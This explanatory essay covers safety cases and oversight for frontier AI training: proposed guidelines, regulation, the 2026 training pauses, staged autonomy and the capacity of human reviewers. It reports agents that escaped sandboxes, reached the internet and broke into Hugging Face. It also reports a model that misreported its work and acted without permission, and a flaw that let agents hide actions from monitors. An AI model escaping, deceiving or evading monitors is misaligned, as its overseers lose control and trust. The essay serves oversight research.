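A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In AI, safety cases first became popular as a way to justify releasing a model, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to the decision to develop one, which includes training.

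Suppose a developer wants to show that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. It might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would detect it if it did, and that someone would then stop it in time. The developer has to provide evidence for each claim, such as the results of attempted break-outs. It also has to explain why one failure wouldn't cause the others, since an agent skilled enough to escape may also be able to hide from the monitors.

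OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how people run the training, and how incidents are investigated.

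The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's plan, agents and people would both review the training data, and developers would adjust the graders to penalise cheating. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors could no longer use that reasoning to detect bad intentions. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this happens too often. They would store records of agents' activity where neither people nor agents can alter them.

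Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家 names the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this. Before the run, staff would also imagine how it might go wrong and write down their objections.

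Another guideline, especially important for self-training, is that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's outputs, for example as training data or as grades for another model, so they can undo the effects. Restoring an earlier version doesn't remove the data the misaligned version wrote, and training on that data can sometimes pass on its traits through subliminal learning.

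The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safety case of this kind wouldn't settle how the company may use the finished model internally. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't confined to one level of management, and would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Counting blocked attempts seems right for a training loop, because they show what the model is learning to do before it succeeds.

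### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these internal risks. Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists self-improvement and automating AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when they assess large-scale risks.

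These rules only partly cover models that a company uses internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets both sets of rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A model that a company never releases but uses to train its successor is therefore mainly subject to the company's own rules.

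### The pauses of 2026 and what followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August and September 2026 after their agents acted outside their permitted scope. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after its latest pause began. During the pause, it cut its research systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to escape. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses, and that none would have let the agents escape both easily and undetected by its monitors.

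The outside evidence is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The review took place earlier in the year, so it doesn't measure the current defences. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

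OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In testing, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) commits the company to training its frontier models without live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release.

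By the end of November, the debate had shifted to limiting AI's abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

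The proposal would measure ability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Much of the progress from self-training is in reasoning, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

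The same report describes Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

### How much autonomy to allow

OpenAI currently automates in stages. A model gets more access as evidence about it accumulates, and people decide at each stage whether the evidence is good enough. The best argument for this is that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a small number of staff a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

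The same case shows the weakness of staged approval. People approved the first stage because their tests didn't cover the failures that followed. Staged approval works only if early failures are small enough to survive and the company is willing to wait. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that companies are willing to wait. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argues that the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that AI companies need overlapping protections like those at nuclear power plants and busy airports.

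Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, propose a different goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. Developers would create benchmarks for this skill and train models to improve at it, as they did for programming.

They argue that having people and AI do research together would be faster as well as safer. Major advances in AI have usually combined new data with new methods, as when the AlexNet network was trained on the ImageNet picture collection, and researchers found these combinations only after many failed attempts. People and AI currently have different strengths, so together they should find the next advance sooner than either would alone. People who take part in each step can also notice when the research is pursuing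 a badly chosen goal.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares joint research with autonomous research, so their claim that human participation speeds up research is unproven. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, which would weaken that claim. The safety argument would still hold, but people would then be accepting slower progress in return for control. They expect successful joint research to end in a system that can improve itself, so the proposal is not a permanent alternative to self-improvement.

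Others think developers should not build autonomous self-improvement for now. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against systems that combine high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence. A system that ran AI research by itself would probably need all three. OpenAI has come close to this view. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

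The strongest reason for such a ban is Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. It is hard to decide where the ban should begin, because automation grows one task at a time, and Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research under human supervision. If the supervisors approved everything without understanding it, the research would be autonomous in practice.

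Developers need good oversight for the partial automation they already have, even if sceptics are right that a fully autonomous loop is far off. The incidents of 2026 happened without such a loop. Weston and Foerster themselves class recursive self-improvement as theoretical and describe AI that redesigns its own architecture and code as in its infancy. Agents also do much better on tasks with a clear score than on open-ended research, which gives the sceptics some support.

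### Can reviewers keep up?

The main objection to human approval is that people can't follow the work, because there is too much of it or it is too difficult. The volume alone rules out checking everything by hand. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per alert, people would need about 168 hours to check one day's alerts, and fewer than one in 100 would be real.

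Developers therefore have AI systems filter the alerts first. If a second system dismissed 98% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real ones, people would have only 28 alerts to check, which would take less than five hours. However, they would miss one more harmful action.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system of this kind. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents examine the full record before they alert a person. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

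OpenAI tested the system on records of a real attack. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack and knew what to look for. A live case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

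An agent can do a lot before staff stop it, even if they respond quickly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have up to 30 more to establish that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the run. An agent that acted every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of the order. Most of the delay therefore comes from recognising that something is wrong, and in serious cases it may be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

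People can check a random sample of work that isn't urgent, such as code that agents have written. If they examine 300 changes thoroughly and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes are faulty. That may be enough for ordinary bugs. But 1% of 100,000 changes is 1,000, and a single deliberate weakness in a security system could cause harm.

Sampling doesn't help if the reviewers can't recognise a fault. AI can help with that too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

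This supports the case for human review with AI assistance, although people in that experiment mostly helped by removing false alarms. Faults that both the person and the assistant miss will still go undetected. This is more likely if the assistant is a version of the model under review, since the two may miss the same faults. The experiment also tested code, where a reviewer can often confirm a suspected bug by running the program. Research conclusions are harder to confirm, and people may have more trouble telling a good criticism of them from a merely persuasive one.

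People can decide whether to release a model without reading everything it has done. OpenAI's staff rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and staying within its authority. People had chosen those tests in advance and could understand the results without following each step of the model's work. Such a decision is only as reliable as the tests, and the long-running model from July had passed the tests OpenAI had at the time.
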